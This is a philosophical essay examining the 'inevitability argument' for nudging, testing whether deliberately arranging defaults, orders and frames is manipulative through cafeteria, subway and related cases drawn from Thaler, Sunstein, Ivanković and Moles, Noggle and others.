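# Is Deliberate Choice Architecture Manipulative If Some Default, Order or Frame Must Always Be Chosen?

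## The argument and what it says cannot be avoided

People's choices depend partly on how their options are presented. Diners take more of the dish at the front of the counter, and employees tend to keep their employer's default pension arrangement. For about two decades, advisers have urged governments and firms to use these effects deliberately, often for the good of the people choosing, and critics have called the practice manipulative. The best-known defence, the inevitability argument, is that every choice has to be presented in some way. Some dish has to be at the front, for example. On this view, if presentation will influence people whatever anyone does, then arranging it deliberately adds no wrong.

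A choice environment is the setting in which someone chooses, including the order of the options, the defaults and the wording. A supermarket shelf is a choice environment even if the person who stocked it never considered how it would affect what shoppers buy. Choice architecture is a choice environment that someone has arranged knowing how it will affect choices. The same shelf becomes choice architecture when a manager puts sweets at a child's eye level because children ask for what they can see. The choice architect is whoever decides the arrangement, in this case the manager.

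A default is what happens if the chooser does nothing. A new phone rings a set number of times before it passes a call to voicemail, and many owners never change the number. A frame is one of several ways of describing the same facts or options. A yoghurt pot can be labelled "95 per cent fat-free" or "5 per cent fat". If more shoppers buy the yoghurt with the first label, the difference is a framing effect, a change in what people choose caused by the frame alone.

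The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge". A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing incentives. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) count placing fruit at eye level as a nudge, but not banning junk food. Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and is open to moral complaint. A familiar example is a colleague who gets her shifts covered by making everyone feel guilty, though philosophers disagree about what makes such influence manipulative.

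### How Thaler and Sunstein put it

The argument dates from 2003, when *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) illustrated it with an example from the authors' own university, the University of Chicago. A change in tax law let employees pay for parking at work out of untaxed income. This apparently benefited everyone who parked, since a space could cost $1,200 a year. The university could either move employees to the new arrangement unless they objected, or keep them on the old one until they sent in a form. It chose to move them. Sunstein and Thaler suspect that if it had required the form, many of the faculty, probably including themselves, would still not have sent it in and would be paying more than they needed to. The university had to have some rule for people who did nothing, and either rule would have affected what people ended up with.

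The law must also choose starting points, on a larger scale. After a car accident, either the driver who caused it pays or the victim bears the loss. A state that leaves the loss with the victim has also made a decision, because it will stop the victim's friends from collecting compensation by force. Such starting points can have large effects. In New Jersey, the default car insurance policy was cheaper and excluded the right to sue, which drivers could add for a higher premium. In Pennsylvania, the default policy was more expensive and included the full right to sue, which drivers could give up for a lower premium. About 20 per cent of New Jersey drivers acquired the full right, while 75 per cent of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. Nobody assigned drivers to states at random, but Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that people in the two states want different things, and they report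 that controlled experiments found the same pattern.

They conclude that where an organisation must make a choice that will affect other people's behaviour, there is "no alternative to a kind of paternalism", and that the anti-paternalist position is therefore "unhelpful—a literal nonstarter". The same sentence appears five years later in *Nudge* with one word changed, making the "antinudge position" the nonstarter.

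Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Wherever people choose, their options come with some order, default or wording.
2. The order, default or wording affects what some of them choose, whichever one is in place.
3. So whoever settles the order, default or wording cannot avoid influencing choices.
4. Nobody does wrong merely by doing what she cannot avoid.
5. So whoever settles the order, default or wording does no wrong by settling it deliberately, with its effect on choices in view.

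Thaler and Sunstein also claim that, since some arrangement must be in place, the choice architect should pick the one that leaves people better off. This is a separate claim, because someone could accept all five lines and still think that a cafeteria should aim at profit, or at fairness to its suppliers. Thaler and Sunstein leave the fourth line unstated, and the fifth introduces the word "deliberately", which does not appear in the earlier lines.

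To illustrate what the first three lines establish, suppose that 100 students pass a counter with fruit and cake on it. Thirty always take fruit, thirty always take cake, and forty take whatever comes first. The manager can put the fruit first, put the cake first, or toss a coin each morning to decide.

| Arrangement | Students taking fruit | Students taking cake | Choices that position decides |
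| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit first | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Cake first | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Coin toss | 70 or 30 | 30 or 70 | 40 |

The last column never changes, because position decides forty lunches every morning, even when the manager flips a coin. The coin only makes the portions of each average fifty over a long run of mornings. She also can't give the forty students what they would have taken "on their own", because there is no such choice and they take whatever comes first. As long as the food stands on a counter and students walk past it, she can't prevent its position from deciding those lunches. She does control which food the forty take and her reason for steering them to it.

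Even people who are trying hard not to influence a choice can end up influencing it. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study by Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes of how much people would pay for safer roads. The researchers showed each person a starting sum and moved it up or down until the person's limits became clear. They knew that the starting sum might affect the answers, but hoped that the effect would be small. For a cut of 4 in 100,000 in the yearly risk of death, people who first saw £25 would pay at most £149, while those who first saw £75 would pay at least £232.

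Still, forty is a number that I made up for no one's benefit but arithmetic's, and in life it varies.

The number of persuadable choosers depends on the choice and on who is making it. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that psychologists have to work hard to find reliable framing effects, and that for many choices a range of equivalent frames gives roughly the same result. People with trading experience, for instance, are less prone to overvalue a thing because they already own it. He also cites researchers who find no remaining evidence for nudging once they correct for journals' preference for positive results. The insurance figures make such a sweeping conclusion hard to accept for defaults. A critic would also find it awkward to rely on, since an arrangement that affects nobody's choices manipulates nobody. But Koralus is right that the second line needs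 checking case by case, because the argument doesn't apply where the forty shrink to none.

### Four claims that sound alike

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, complain that defenders of nudging have called paternalism, nudging and choice architecture inevitable "almost interchangeably". They distinguish these three claims from one another and from the plainer claim that contexts influence choices.

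Paternalism is avoidable on its defenders' own definition. Sunstein and Thaler count a policy as paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices so as to make them better off. A cafeteria manager who sells the front position to the supplier offering the largest bribe is not trying to make her customers better off. In *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, Kelly considers a more charitable reading, on which paternalism is the manager's only decent option, and finds that this fails too. He imagines a cafeteria in Ohio that can give its best spot to either Chilean sea bass with greens or a local egg salad. The fish is better for the customers' health, but the egg salad does less harm to the environment. A manager who promotes the egg salad for the sake of people in general means well but is not a paternalist. She can use evidence about framing to predict what each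 arrangement will do, but she has to get her standard for ranking the results from somewhere else.

Nudging is avoidable too, though the ways of avoiding it are unlikely to satisfy critics. If a nudge must by definition aim at the chooser's own good, as Ivanković and Moles read *Nudge*, then a manager who avoids paternalism also avoids nudging. If a nudge can have other aims, she can still stop nudging by doing something stronger, such as taking cake off the menu or putting it so far away that fetching it takes real effort. Students who dislike being steered are unlikely to welcome either change.

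Contexts do influence choices, and Ivanković and Moles call this trivially true. Opponents of nudging accept it, and they have never objected to the fact that something must go at the front of the counter.

Choice architecture is not inevitable in general, because many people who lay out counters have no idea what the layout does. They produce choice environments without producing choice architecture. Ivanković and Moles argue, however, that choice architecture becomes inevitable for anyone who meets the prediction condition, which is being able to reliably foresee the effects of every available arrangement, including leaving things as they are. Such a person chooses among known effects even if she changes nothing. This inevitability claim is neither false nor trivial, but it does not settle whether changing the arrangement and leaving it alone are morally equivalent.

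Much of the inevitability argument's persuasive force comes from shifting between these claims. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) make this shift within two pages in *Libertarian Paternalism*, a short article for economists. They first define a paternalistic policy by its goal, which is to make people better off, and then write that "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices, is often unavoidable". But a policy can affect choices without having that goal. They have shown that contextual influence is unavoidable, yet they use this result to set aside the "less interesting question of whether to be paternalistic or not", which was a question about goals. An early critic in Cato Unbound saw a framing effect here, because people tend to accept a description as they find it, and this one presented paternalism as inevitable.

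The argument in *Nudge* shifts between two meanings of a different word, "nudge". Thaler and Sunstein mention an employer who pays staff every two weeks instead of monthly and is surprised to find that they save more, because two months of the year now bring three pay cheques. They call this an unintentional nudge. If nudges include unintended effects, some nudging may well be unavoidable. But critics of nudging object to the employer who chose the pay dates for their effect, and that employer could have done otherwise.

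### Weather, moonlight and the rainforest

Part of the dispute is therefore about how broadly the terms apply. In *Nudge*, a choice architect is anyone responsible for organising the context in which people decide, and most choice architects do not realise that they are one. This includes an official who lays out a ballot paper without considering the effect of order. Sunstein later extended the terms to cases where nobody arranged the context. In *The Ethics of Nudging*, Sunstein (2015) writes that "Nature itself nudges; so does the weather", and in a passage that Koralus quotes he finds choice architecture in a sunny day, a steep hill and "a full (and romantic) moon".

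Koralus replies by comparing this to the claim that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities. Planners shaped many cities, but many old ones grew bit by bit as people built around whatever constraints they met. One could stretch "urban planning" to cover those too, but Koralus does not see what anyone would gain by it. In the same way, one could call unexplored parts of the Amazon rainforest garden architecture and conclude that garden architecture is inevitable.

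The comparison does not refute Sunstein, who may use the word as he likes, but it shows a drawback of the wide sense. In that sense, "choice architecture is inevitable" is true because it means only that choices happen somewhere, and it implies nothing about a person who arranges a counter with a result in mind. In the narrow sense, which Ivanković and Moles also use, the statement would imply something about her, but it depends on the prediction condition being true.

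Sunstein applies the term "choice architecture" broadly, even to moonlight, because people tend to think that there is no influence unless somebody designed it, and they forget how much of ordinary life depends on rules that somebody once set. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, a reply to critics, lists contract and property law among these rules, along with shop layouts and the numbering of television channels. The point about law is a good one, but including moonlight weakens it. Thaler and Sunstein themselves had objected to people who talk as if legal defaults came "from nature or from the sky", because a legislature or a court had set those defaults and could be held responsible for them. Using one term for both contract rules and moonlight hides that difference.

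### "Not manipulative" and "permissible"

The fifth line of the argument, that the choice architect does no wrong, can mean either that what she does is not manipulative or that it is permissible. A son who plays on his father's vanity to get him to see a doctor about chest pains is manipulating him, but many people would say that this is permissible. A manager who takes a bribe to serve only one supplier's dish does wrong without manipulating anyone, since she has left nothing to choose.

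Philosophers call an act pro tanto wrong if something counts against it that other reasons may outweigh. According to Ivanković and Moles, opponents hold that arranging a choice environment for its predictable effects is at least pro tanto wrong. A defender could grant this and reply that healthier lunches are worth it, but she would then be conceding that the arrangement is manipulative, though permissible. The inevitability argument is more ambitious because it is meant to show that there is nothing to outweigh. Ivanković and Moles defend a version of this claim limited to people who meet the prediction condition. They argue that, in the case of these people, complaints about using choice architecture as such no longer apply, but complaints about what a given arrangement promotes still do.

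Sunstein's conclusion is more modest than the fifth line. In *The Ethics of Nudging* he says that it is "pointless to object to choice architecture or nudging as such" but reasonable to object to particular nudges. Some are objectionable because the choice architect has illicit ends. He also leaves room for objections to "well-motivated but manipulative interventions", certainly where people have not consented to them, because such interventions can undermine autonomy and dignity. A companion paper, *Nudging and Choice Architecture* (Sunstein 2015), adds that it is reasonable to worry about nudges by government. Still, he thinks the problem cases are the minority, and elsewhere describes nudges as "generally transparent rather than covert or forms of manipulation".

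In his reply to critics, Sunstein cites a survey that suggests why people object to particular nudges. Hagman and colleagues asked 952 people in Sweden and the United States about eight nudges. A cafeteria that put healthy food at eye level and snacks behind the counter was acceptable to 82.6 per cent of the Swedes and 76.4 per cent of the Americans. But only 42.9 per cent of the Americans favoured registering people as organ donors unless they opted out, and only 45.7 per cent favoured adding a climate fee to air fares with the same opt-out. Sunstein guesses that the respondents were applying a rule that choice architects should not use people's inertia or inattention against them. He takes that rule seriously, but says his guess needs testing. The survey shows that people can accept one nudge and reject another without objecting to all influence, though it cannot show that the respondents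 were right.

The position has hardly changed since. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, a chapter of his book *Manipulation*, again calls it pointless to object to nudging as such but reasonable to object to particular nudges. On this reading, inevitability answers an objection to all influence on choice, which few critics make, but doesn't settle what makes a particular order, default or frame manipulative. Critics say it is the knowledge and purpose of the person behind it. If they are right, it is not pointless to object to choice architecture in the narrow sense. A school could meet that objection by leaving its counters as it found them, unless knowing how their arrangement affects choices already puts it in the same position as a school that rearranged them.

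## The school cafeteria: is intending an effect worse than foreseeing it?

Carolyn, the manager in Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, directs food services for a large school system. She can tell the staff of each cafeteria how to set out the food, and she has noticed that students take more of whatever catches their eye. Ivanković and Moles list four of the policies open to her. She could aim for profit, leave the layout to chance, steer students towards the food she thinks best for them, or steer them towards the food they think best for themselves. Whichever she picks, she will know roughly how it will affect what students eat.

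In Law & Liberty's *The Paternal State and the Police State*, a critic of Thaler and Sunstein objects that Carolyn's customers are children, so her case is about standing in for parents and not about paternalism in the usual sense. This matters to who may decide what is good for the students, but it matters less to whether Carolyn manipulates them, since adults can manipulate children as well as each other. Ivanković and Moles imagine a customer who can speak for himself. He has read a magazine article about cafeterias that use visual cues to promote healthy eating, recognises the layout, and tells Carolyn that he resents her manipulating him. She replies that she had to choose some layout and would have known the effects of any of them.

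### The customer's case

The customer complains that Carolyn arranged the food to get a result from him. According to Ivanković and Moles, Grüne-Yanoff (2012) similarly argues that a government can avoid a morally suspect relationship with the people it governs by declining to become a nudger.

Hausman and Welch (2010) try to say what is suspect about it in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They distinguish freedom, which depends on the alternatives a person can choose from, from autonomy, which is the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives her staff a new option. An employer who designs the plan around her staff's known weaknesses, so that they will save more, also pushes them towards it. Staff at both firms are equally free, but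 at the second their savings partly reflect the employer's tactics. Hausman and Welch's extreme case is an imaginary government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television screens too briefly for viewers to notice. They think this might threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than a penalty for not wearing a seat belt does, because a driver who buckles up to avoid the penalty has at least made a choice.

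Carolyn is doing nothing like that, as Hausman and Welch acknowledge. The position of the dishes would have influenced some of her students however she arranged them. Hausman and Welch also grant that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid it. But they add that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even where the unshaped choice would have been just as flawed. Carolyn could arrange the dishes without calculating how their position will influence students, even though it will influence some of them anyway.

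Sunstein answers the worry about agency by saying that people always exercise it within some choice architecture. Hausman and Welch can agree, since their complaint is about what the person arranging the choices intended. They compare her to someone making an argument. A speaker may win people over with her smile or air of authority, and perhaps no speaker can persuade by reasons alone, but trying to convince people with facts is still very different from trying to take advantage of their inattention.

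The comparison is a good one because the speaker can't avoid having a face, just as Carolyn can't serve lunch without a counter. It is weaker on what the target loses. Hausman and Welch say that exploiting people's flaws replaces their judgement with the nudger's, which can happen only if they have a judgement to replace. The forty students in the earlier example, who take whatever comes first, may have none about fruit and cake. A student who has resolved to eat less cake but gives in at the front of the queue does have one, and Carolyn is helping him act on it. The complaint best fits a student who would prefer cake if he stopped to think, but takes the fruit because it is there. Any large school will have some students like this. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015) point out in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond* that some people prefer tasty food to healthy food even with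 the risks in mind, and that almost any nudge will steer a few people against their own preferences.

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, focus on responsibility. They accept that a context can influence people in predictable ways by accident, but they reserve the word "nudge" for an intentional attempt to influence someone. They argue that such an attempt has to be justified, and that the fact that contexts always influence people can't justify it, just as a murderer can't defend himself by pleading that everyone dies eventually.

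The murder analogy refutes the crudest version of the inevitability argument, which holds that anyone may cause an effect that happens anyway. It fits Carolyn less well, because the murderer could have left his victim alone, while she can't avoid influencing the forty students. Hansen and Jespersen also overstate their case when they make intention a precondition of any moral assessment. A roofer who throws tiles into the street without looking is responsible if he injures someone, even though he didn't intend to. If people are responsible for what they could have foreseen, then a manager who knows how her counter affects students' choices can't escape responsibility by leaving it as it is. Hansen and Jespersen come close to saying this themselves when they mention an argument that choice architects who understand such effects have a duty not to ignore them.

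### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles build their defence on that kind of knowledge. In their version of the case, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria but keeps her expertise. They distinguish her control over the choice environment, which anyone with the authority to move the trays would have, from her control over its effects on customers, which requires knowing what moving the trays will do. A manager who moves them without this knowledge changes what people eat but does not control it in this sense. Ivanković and Moles think that critics who complain of manipulation are worried about control over effects.

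They contrast Carolyn with Naïve Bill, who has spent a week in "Heuristics School" and understands the effects of exactly one layout. Bill gets a cafeteria to manage and tries out his one insight. The customer has a fair complaint against him, because Bill could have left the insight unused and would then have had no control over what his customers took. Carolyn has no such way out, because she meets the prediction condition. Their argument then goes as follows:

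1. Control over the effects of a choice environment takes both the power to change it and the ability to predict what each version will do.
2. Someone who has the power and meets the prediction condition has this control whichever version she picks, including the one she found.
3. So she cannot avoid having it, and cannot be at fault for having it.
4. So it makes no considerable moral difference whether she rearranges the environment or leaves it alone.

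To support the last step, Ivanković and Moles continue the story. The customer organises a protest and Carolyn loses her job. A skeleton staff takes over, without knowing what they are doing, and by chance sets out the food almost exactly as she did. The school then hires James, who knows as much as Carolyn. He sees what the layout will do and happily leaves it in place. Carolyn arranged the food and James didn't, but they have the same knowledge and their customers eat the same lunches. Ivanković and Moles conclude that the customer's complaint is equally good, or equally bad, against both of them.

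They describe the result as a difference between the form of an influence and its content. Form includes whether somebody changed the counter on purpose, and content is what the counter gets people to eat. For managers who meet the prediction condition, only content is left to judge. If nobody planned cafeteria A's layout, and cafeteria B's layout draws attention to healthy dishes that students would otherwise overlook, the lack of planning does not count in A's favour. The manager may have to justify what she promotes with reasons her customers could accept.

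The condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because Ivanković and Moles ask only for a "fairly good idea" and a good track record, and they allow occasional mistakes. Carolyn might want to sell a vegan dish in a town of meat eaters and realise that customers would notice and resist the push if she put it in the most prominent spot, so she uses the second most prominent. She doesn't have to know what any particular customer will do, just as a casino designer can't say who will pull which lever, only that most gamblers will leave with less money than they brought. Nor does she have to be an expert if her options are few. A prison warden who has only green and red paint, and good evidence that green calms prisoners and red excites them, is in Carolyn's position as soon as the walls need painting.

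Ivanković and Moles argue that a designed layout often influences customers less than one that came about by accident. If customers want a balanced diet but keep giving in to the previous manager's dessert display, moving the desserts replaces a strong influence with a weaker one. Hausman and Welch distinguish designs that distort people's decisions further from designs that don't, and they put Carolyn's in the second group. So neither side thinks the strength of her influence is the problem.

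### What James wants

Two distinctions in moral philosophy bear on James's case. One is between acting and omitting, such as pushing someone into a lake and failing to throw him a rope. The other is between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. A dentist foresees that the drill will hurt but doesn't intend it, and she would be pleased if it didn't. James omits where Carolyn acts. But since he is happy with the layout, he may well intend its effects too, so comparing him with Carolyn tests only the difference between acting and omitting. Ivanković and Moles notice that his intentions are unclear and argue about intention separately. They add that a manager fitting out a new building has no existing layout to leave alone, so the question of omission doesn't arise for her. She could still choose a layout for its looks while foreseeing its other effects.

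To test whether intention matters, suppose that James is merely busy. He knows that the layout sells fruit, but he leaves it because moving the counters would take him a weekend. If the skeleton staff had put the cake in front, he would have left that too, whereas the happy James would have moved it. So what the students eat depends on James's wishes for them only in the happy James's case. Hausman and Welch's phrase about imposing one's will therefore fits Carolyn and the happy James but not the busy James, even though he knows everything they know.

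This is a problem for the claim that knowledge leaves a manager no choice. Ivanković and Moles quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who writes that once behavioural science has shown how choices work, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". The case of the busy James suggests that only the knowledge is forced. A manager who meets the prediction condition can still refuse to place the food according to what she wants other people to eat.

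Ivanković and Moles themselves claim only that the difference between intending and foreseeing shrinks when the effect is nearly certain. They don't say by how much, and they leave it to opponents to show that the remaining difference affects what a manager may do. Their best example is a dish with added iron. It would help most customers but could badly harm anyone with haemochromatosis, a rare condition in which iron builds up and damages vital organs. A manager who knows this and displays the dish prominently can't excuse herself by saying she only meant to help the others. She would be just as accountable if she had found the dish in that spot and left it there.

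The iron example shows that a lack of bad intentions doesn't excuse a manager, but it doesn't show that intentions are irrelevant. A driver who aims at a child is more culpable than one who knowingly endangers children by speeding past a school, though both are seriously at fault. But James, the busy manager, avoids imposing his will on the students because he doesn't care what they eat, and few parents would prefer him to Carolyn. If she wrongs the students in a way he doesn't, the wrong seems small.

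### Innocent, or equally answerable?

If Carolyn and the happy James are on a par, then the complaint holds against both of them or against neither, and the comparison alone doesn't settle which. A shopkeeper who takes over a shop with a misleading price sign in the window, and leaves it up because it brings in customers, is about as much to blame as the person who painted it. Nobody would infer from this that the painter was innocent. Likewise, a cafeteria customer who was sure from the start that Carolyn was manipulating him could extend his complaint to James.

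Ivanković and Moles infer Carolyn's innocence from parity by adding that she can't be at fault for picking some layout with predictable effects, since she had to pick one. They admit that it might seem odd to hold her accountable for the effects of layouts she never touched while clearing her of the customer's charge. They reply that she must account for which layout she chose, but not for having chosen one. This is sensible, but the customer objected to her choosing the layout in order to influence him, not to her having chosen one.

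The shopkeeper could also have taken the sign down, which raises the question of how much of her influence Carolyn could remove. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell argued in 2005 that contexts sway people only while those people remain open to irrational influences, and that merely asking people for their reasons can weaken a framing effect. Ivanković and Moles reply with a story about Jeff, a final-year student. Carolyn puts up posters about how layouts affect choices and has her staff prompt students to think about what they are taking. Jeff reads the posters for several days and follows the advice. Then he gets busy with exams and friends, the prompts lose their novelty, and the layout influences what he takes for lunch again. He could resist this layout if he kept at it, but he doesn't have enough attention to do the same for every form, shelf and screen in his life.

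Jeff's story makes it very plausible that posters will never free all forty students, but it doesn't show that Carolyn may leave the posters out. If they would free ten students, her influence on those ten was avoidable, and she can call it inevitable only for the other thirty. Ivanković and Moles don't object to such measures, but their argument demands more of Carolyn than her reply to the customer suggests.

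A school could also do without a choice architect, either by leaving the layout to chance or by keeping people with behavioural expertise out of the job. Ivanković and Moles concede that this is conceivable in some cases. They think a ban on experts would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge is spreading and nobody can easily check what a designer had in mind. It would also deprive people of useful guidance on health, money and safety, and sometimes leave them to sellers who exploit the same weaknesses for profit. These are good reasons to keep Carolyn. But if the school could do without her and keeps her for these benefits, it is weighing them against the customer's objection, which implies that the objection has some weight. The claim that her use of choice architecture is not even pro tanto wrong therefore depends on cases in which the school cannot do without her.

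### Does Bill have more to answer for?

Suppose that Bill and Carolyn run neighbouring cafeterias. Both put the fruit first so that students will eat more of it, and both succeed. Carolyn can predict the effects of the other layouts too, but Bill can't. On Ivanković and Moles's view, Bill's customers can therefore complain of manipulation and Carolyn's can't. Bill could remove the grounds for complaint by learning to predict the effects of the other layouts, even if he kept the fruit where it is.

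They also discuss Bridget, who can predict the effects of various techniques but not of all her options. They treat inevitability as a threshold, and Bridget hasn't reached it, however close she is. But they think her duty not to control people's choices weighs less than it would for someone who knew less, because she could pursue more good ends.

| Manager | Layouts whose effects the manager can predict | What the manager does | Does the complaint about method stand? |
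| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carolyn | All | Rearranges the counter | No |
| James | All | Leaves an accidental layout in place | No |
| Bridget | Several | Uses one that she understands | Yes, but it weighs less |
| Bill | One | Uses the one that he understands | Yes |

The verdict on Bill isn't absurd. Only people who had no alternative can use that as an excuse, and sometimes those are the better-informed people. Nobody can blame a driver for taking a flooded road if she knows that every road out of town is flooded, but if she knows about only one flooded road, she should try another. However, the other road might have been dry, whereas every layout Bill could choose will influence his customers. Ignoring his insight and placing the dishes arbitrarily would reduce his control over their lunches without giving them any more, because the position of the dishes would still decide what they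 ate.

It is also hard to see how Bill could know the effects of only one layout, since knowing that fruit sells better at the front means knowing that it sells worse somewhere else. If the counter holds only fruit and cake, there is little more to learn, and Bill meets the prediction condition after a week of classes, much as the warden does with his two tins of paint. If the kitchen adds soup and sandwiches, there are layouts whose effects he can't predict, and he loses his excuse. But it would be strange if whether Bill wrongs the person eating the fruit depended on whether the kitchen also serves soup.

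Bill may seem worse than Carolyn simply because he is trying out techniques he only half understands on people who came in for lunch, and he might harm them. Ivanković and Moles say that if some behavioural expertise is going to be present anyway, it is better to have a lot of it. But this objection concerns Bill's competence. It would not apply to Carolyn even if she could easily have avoided influencing anyone, so it does not support the inevitability argument.

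### Knobe's experiments

Ivanković and Moles also offer some evidence that foreseeing an effect can be as bad as intending it. They cite experiments that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, in which people often treated a harm that someone had only foreseen as if that person had intended it. In a footnote, they grant that people usually did not treat foreseen benefits as intended.

The footnote matters a great deal here because the standard case for nudging is about benefits. Unlike Carolyn, another manager might put the fruit by the door because the bowl looks cheerful there, knowing that students will take more of it. If people judge cafeterias as they judged Knobe's cases, they will tend to say that Carolyn improved the students' diets intentionally and that this manager did not. They would then be distinguishing intending from foreseeing in just the kind of case where Ivanković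 and Moles want to play down the difference.

They could answer that the customer regards the steering itself as a harm, whatever it does for his diet. If other people share his view, Knobe's pattern suggests they will judge that the manager with the cheerful bowl also steered him intentionally. Intending the effect would then be no worse than foreseeing it. But Carolyn was the one who needed a defence, and this answer would make the other manager look worse without making her look any better.

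A further problem is that these experiments record when people call an effect intentional, not whether the intention makes an act worse. Since people answered differently for harms and benefits, their view of whether an effect was bad may have influenced whether they called it intentional. If so, we can't use their answers to determine whether the intention made it bad.

In another footnote, Ivanković and Moles allow that intention might matter where someone inflicts a harm as a means to something good. On one reading of the doctrine of double effect, such a harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that is only a side effect. They say that none of their examples involves a harm used as a means, which is right if harm means damage to someone's health. But if Carolyn harms the customer by bypassing his judgement, as he believes, then she uses that harm to get the fruit onto his tray, whereas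 for the manager with the cheerful bowl it is a side effect. So a critic who thinks that bypassing someone's judgement harms him can accept what Ivanković and Moles say about the doctrine and still hold that Carolyn's intention counts against her. The dispute is then about whether bypassing someone's judgement is a harm, and Carolyn's skill at prediction has no bearing on that.

### Deciding what to contribute to

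*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen 2022) contains a defence of Carolyn that could work even if intending an effect is different from foreseeing it. Pedersen addresses the objection that choice architects who shape choices on purpose substitute their judgement for other people's and impose their will on them. She argues that choice architects will contribute to people's choices whatever they do, and that for this very reason they may consider which choices they contribute to. Whether they want to contribute to a behaviour by the way they organise a choice is often, she argues, within their own "legitimate sphere of control". She applies this argument to states as well.

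A person's legitimate sphere of control covers the things that are hers to decide. Suppose a friend asks Ana to drive him to a casino. He decides whether to gamble, and she decides whether to drive. If she refuses because she doesn't want to help him lose money, she is acting on a view about his gambling, but she hasn't taken the decision away from him. Similarly, students decide what to eat, and Carolyn decides which food goes in the best spot in the cafeteria. She can put the fruit there because she wants them to take it, without claiming any authority over what they eat.

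This avoids the strange verdict on Bill. He also contributes to his customers' lunches, so he may use the little that he knows, regardless of how many layouts he understands. James gains nothing by being busy, because he contributes to the same lunches as Carolyn without thinking about them.

But Ana refuses openly, and her friend can call a taxi. Her refusal also leaves his thinking as it was, whereas the extra students who take Carolyn's fruit are ones who aren't thinking about it. If Ana had agreed to drive and then headed for the cinema, hoping her friend would be too busy with his phone to notice, she would still have been deciding where to drive her own car, but he would have had good reason to be angry. Pedersen's argument gives Carolyn a right to care which lunches she contributes to, but it is less clear that she has a right to contribute to them by any means.

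It is harder still to say what belongs to a government's own sphere, since a government acts with powers its citizens gave it. Hausman and Welch think that an organised official effort to shape choices looks like disrespectful social control, even when people's decisions are already flawed. Schmidt, in *The Power to Nudge*, describes a related worry that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or mandates, so citizens find it harder to control a government that uses them. Ivanković and Moles count him among the writers who would permit nudging only if it is transparent enough for people who disagree with a nudge to avoid it.

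Carolyn could partly meet that demand by putting up a sign at the counter saying that the fruit comes first because the school hopes students will eat more of it. She would then be more like the Ana who says no to her friend's face. Jeff will have stopped reading the sign by exam time, but he will have had the chance to object.

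## The crowded subway car: can an unavoidable influence still be misused?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle uses the following case against the inevitability argument. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so full that passengers can't help bumping into each other. A rival for the same job is standing near the door, and just as the doors close, Jones bumps him out onto the platform to make him late. The rival was bound to be bumped on that journey, but this doesn't entitle Jones to bump him out of the door. Likewise, Noggle argues, people are always under some non-rational influence, but this doesn't by itself make it legitimate to use such influence on purpose.

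The case targets the argument's last step. Jones can't avoid bumping people, but that doesn't make it innocent to bump someone deliberately for the effect. Noggle limits the conclusion with the words "by itself." Deliberate influence may still be innocent, but its defenders must show more than that some influence was unavoidable.

### What Jones adds

A defender of nudging can answer that Jones could easily have avoided shoving his rival. Suppose the crowding made a dozen light knocks inevitable between two stations. Jones's shove was an additional, harder knock, and without it the rival would have stayed on the train. Someone who reads two options aloud adds no such extra influence. One option has to come first, and it gets whatever advantage that position brings. The reader's reason for choosing the order, good or bad, doesn't increase that advantage.

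Jones's conduct also looks bad for two reasons that have little to do with the argument. People have a claim against being shoved, whatever the result. And the rival loses his chance at a job, whereas a nudge is supposed to leave people better off. A fairer test would vary Jones's aim and involve no extra force or shoving.

This repaired version of the example is not in the encyclopedia entry. The car is just as full, and three passengers want to get off at the next stop, where the doors will open only briefly. Jones has to stand in one of the three remaining places. On the left he would block a student, in the middle a tourist, and on the right his rival. Whoever he blocks will miss the stop and arrive ten minutes late. Jones works this out and stands on the right so that his rival will miss the start of the interview.

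Wherever Jones now stands, one person will be ten minutes late, so his choice doesn't add to the total delay. The rival still seems to have a complaint, and "I had to stand somewhere" doesn't answer it. Suppose a teacher has thirty pupils and twenty-nine seats on the coach, so she has to leave one child behind. If she picks a boy because his father once complained about her, she wrongs him, even though some child had to stay and any of them would have been just as disappointed.

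The rival can object to Jones's reason for delaying him. Jones has a small power to decide who is late, which he can't get rid of, and he uses it to gain an advantage in a contest that the interviewers were supposed to decide. Neither the delay nor Jones's knowledge of whom he is delaying is enough to explain the wrong. If Jones had stood on the right without noticing his rival, the rival would merely have been unlucky. Jones might also have knowingly delayed him because the student had an exam and the tourist was travelling with a sick child, and he could have told his rival so to his face.

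The repaired case doesn't support the view that deliberate influence is always wrong either. In place of the rival, Jones could block a stranger who has told his friend that he is getting off at Central but is about to get off at the wrong stop. The car is too noisy for Jones to tell him, so Jones stands in his way until the doors close. Jones deliberately affects where the man ends up, yet the man is more likely to thank him than to complain.

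Jones never influences what anyone chooses, though. He blocks a rival who has already decided to get off. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, separates psychological manipulation, which changes someone's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the circumstances. Some situational manipulation works without changing anyone's mind, as when a party redraws electoral districts and wins more seats from the same votes. Jones's blocking is at most manipulation of that sort. The case shows that someone can misuse a power over other people that he couldn't avoid having, but not whether putting an option first manipulates the person who then picks it.

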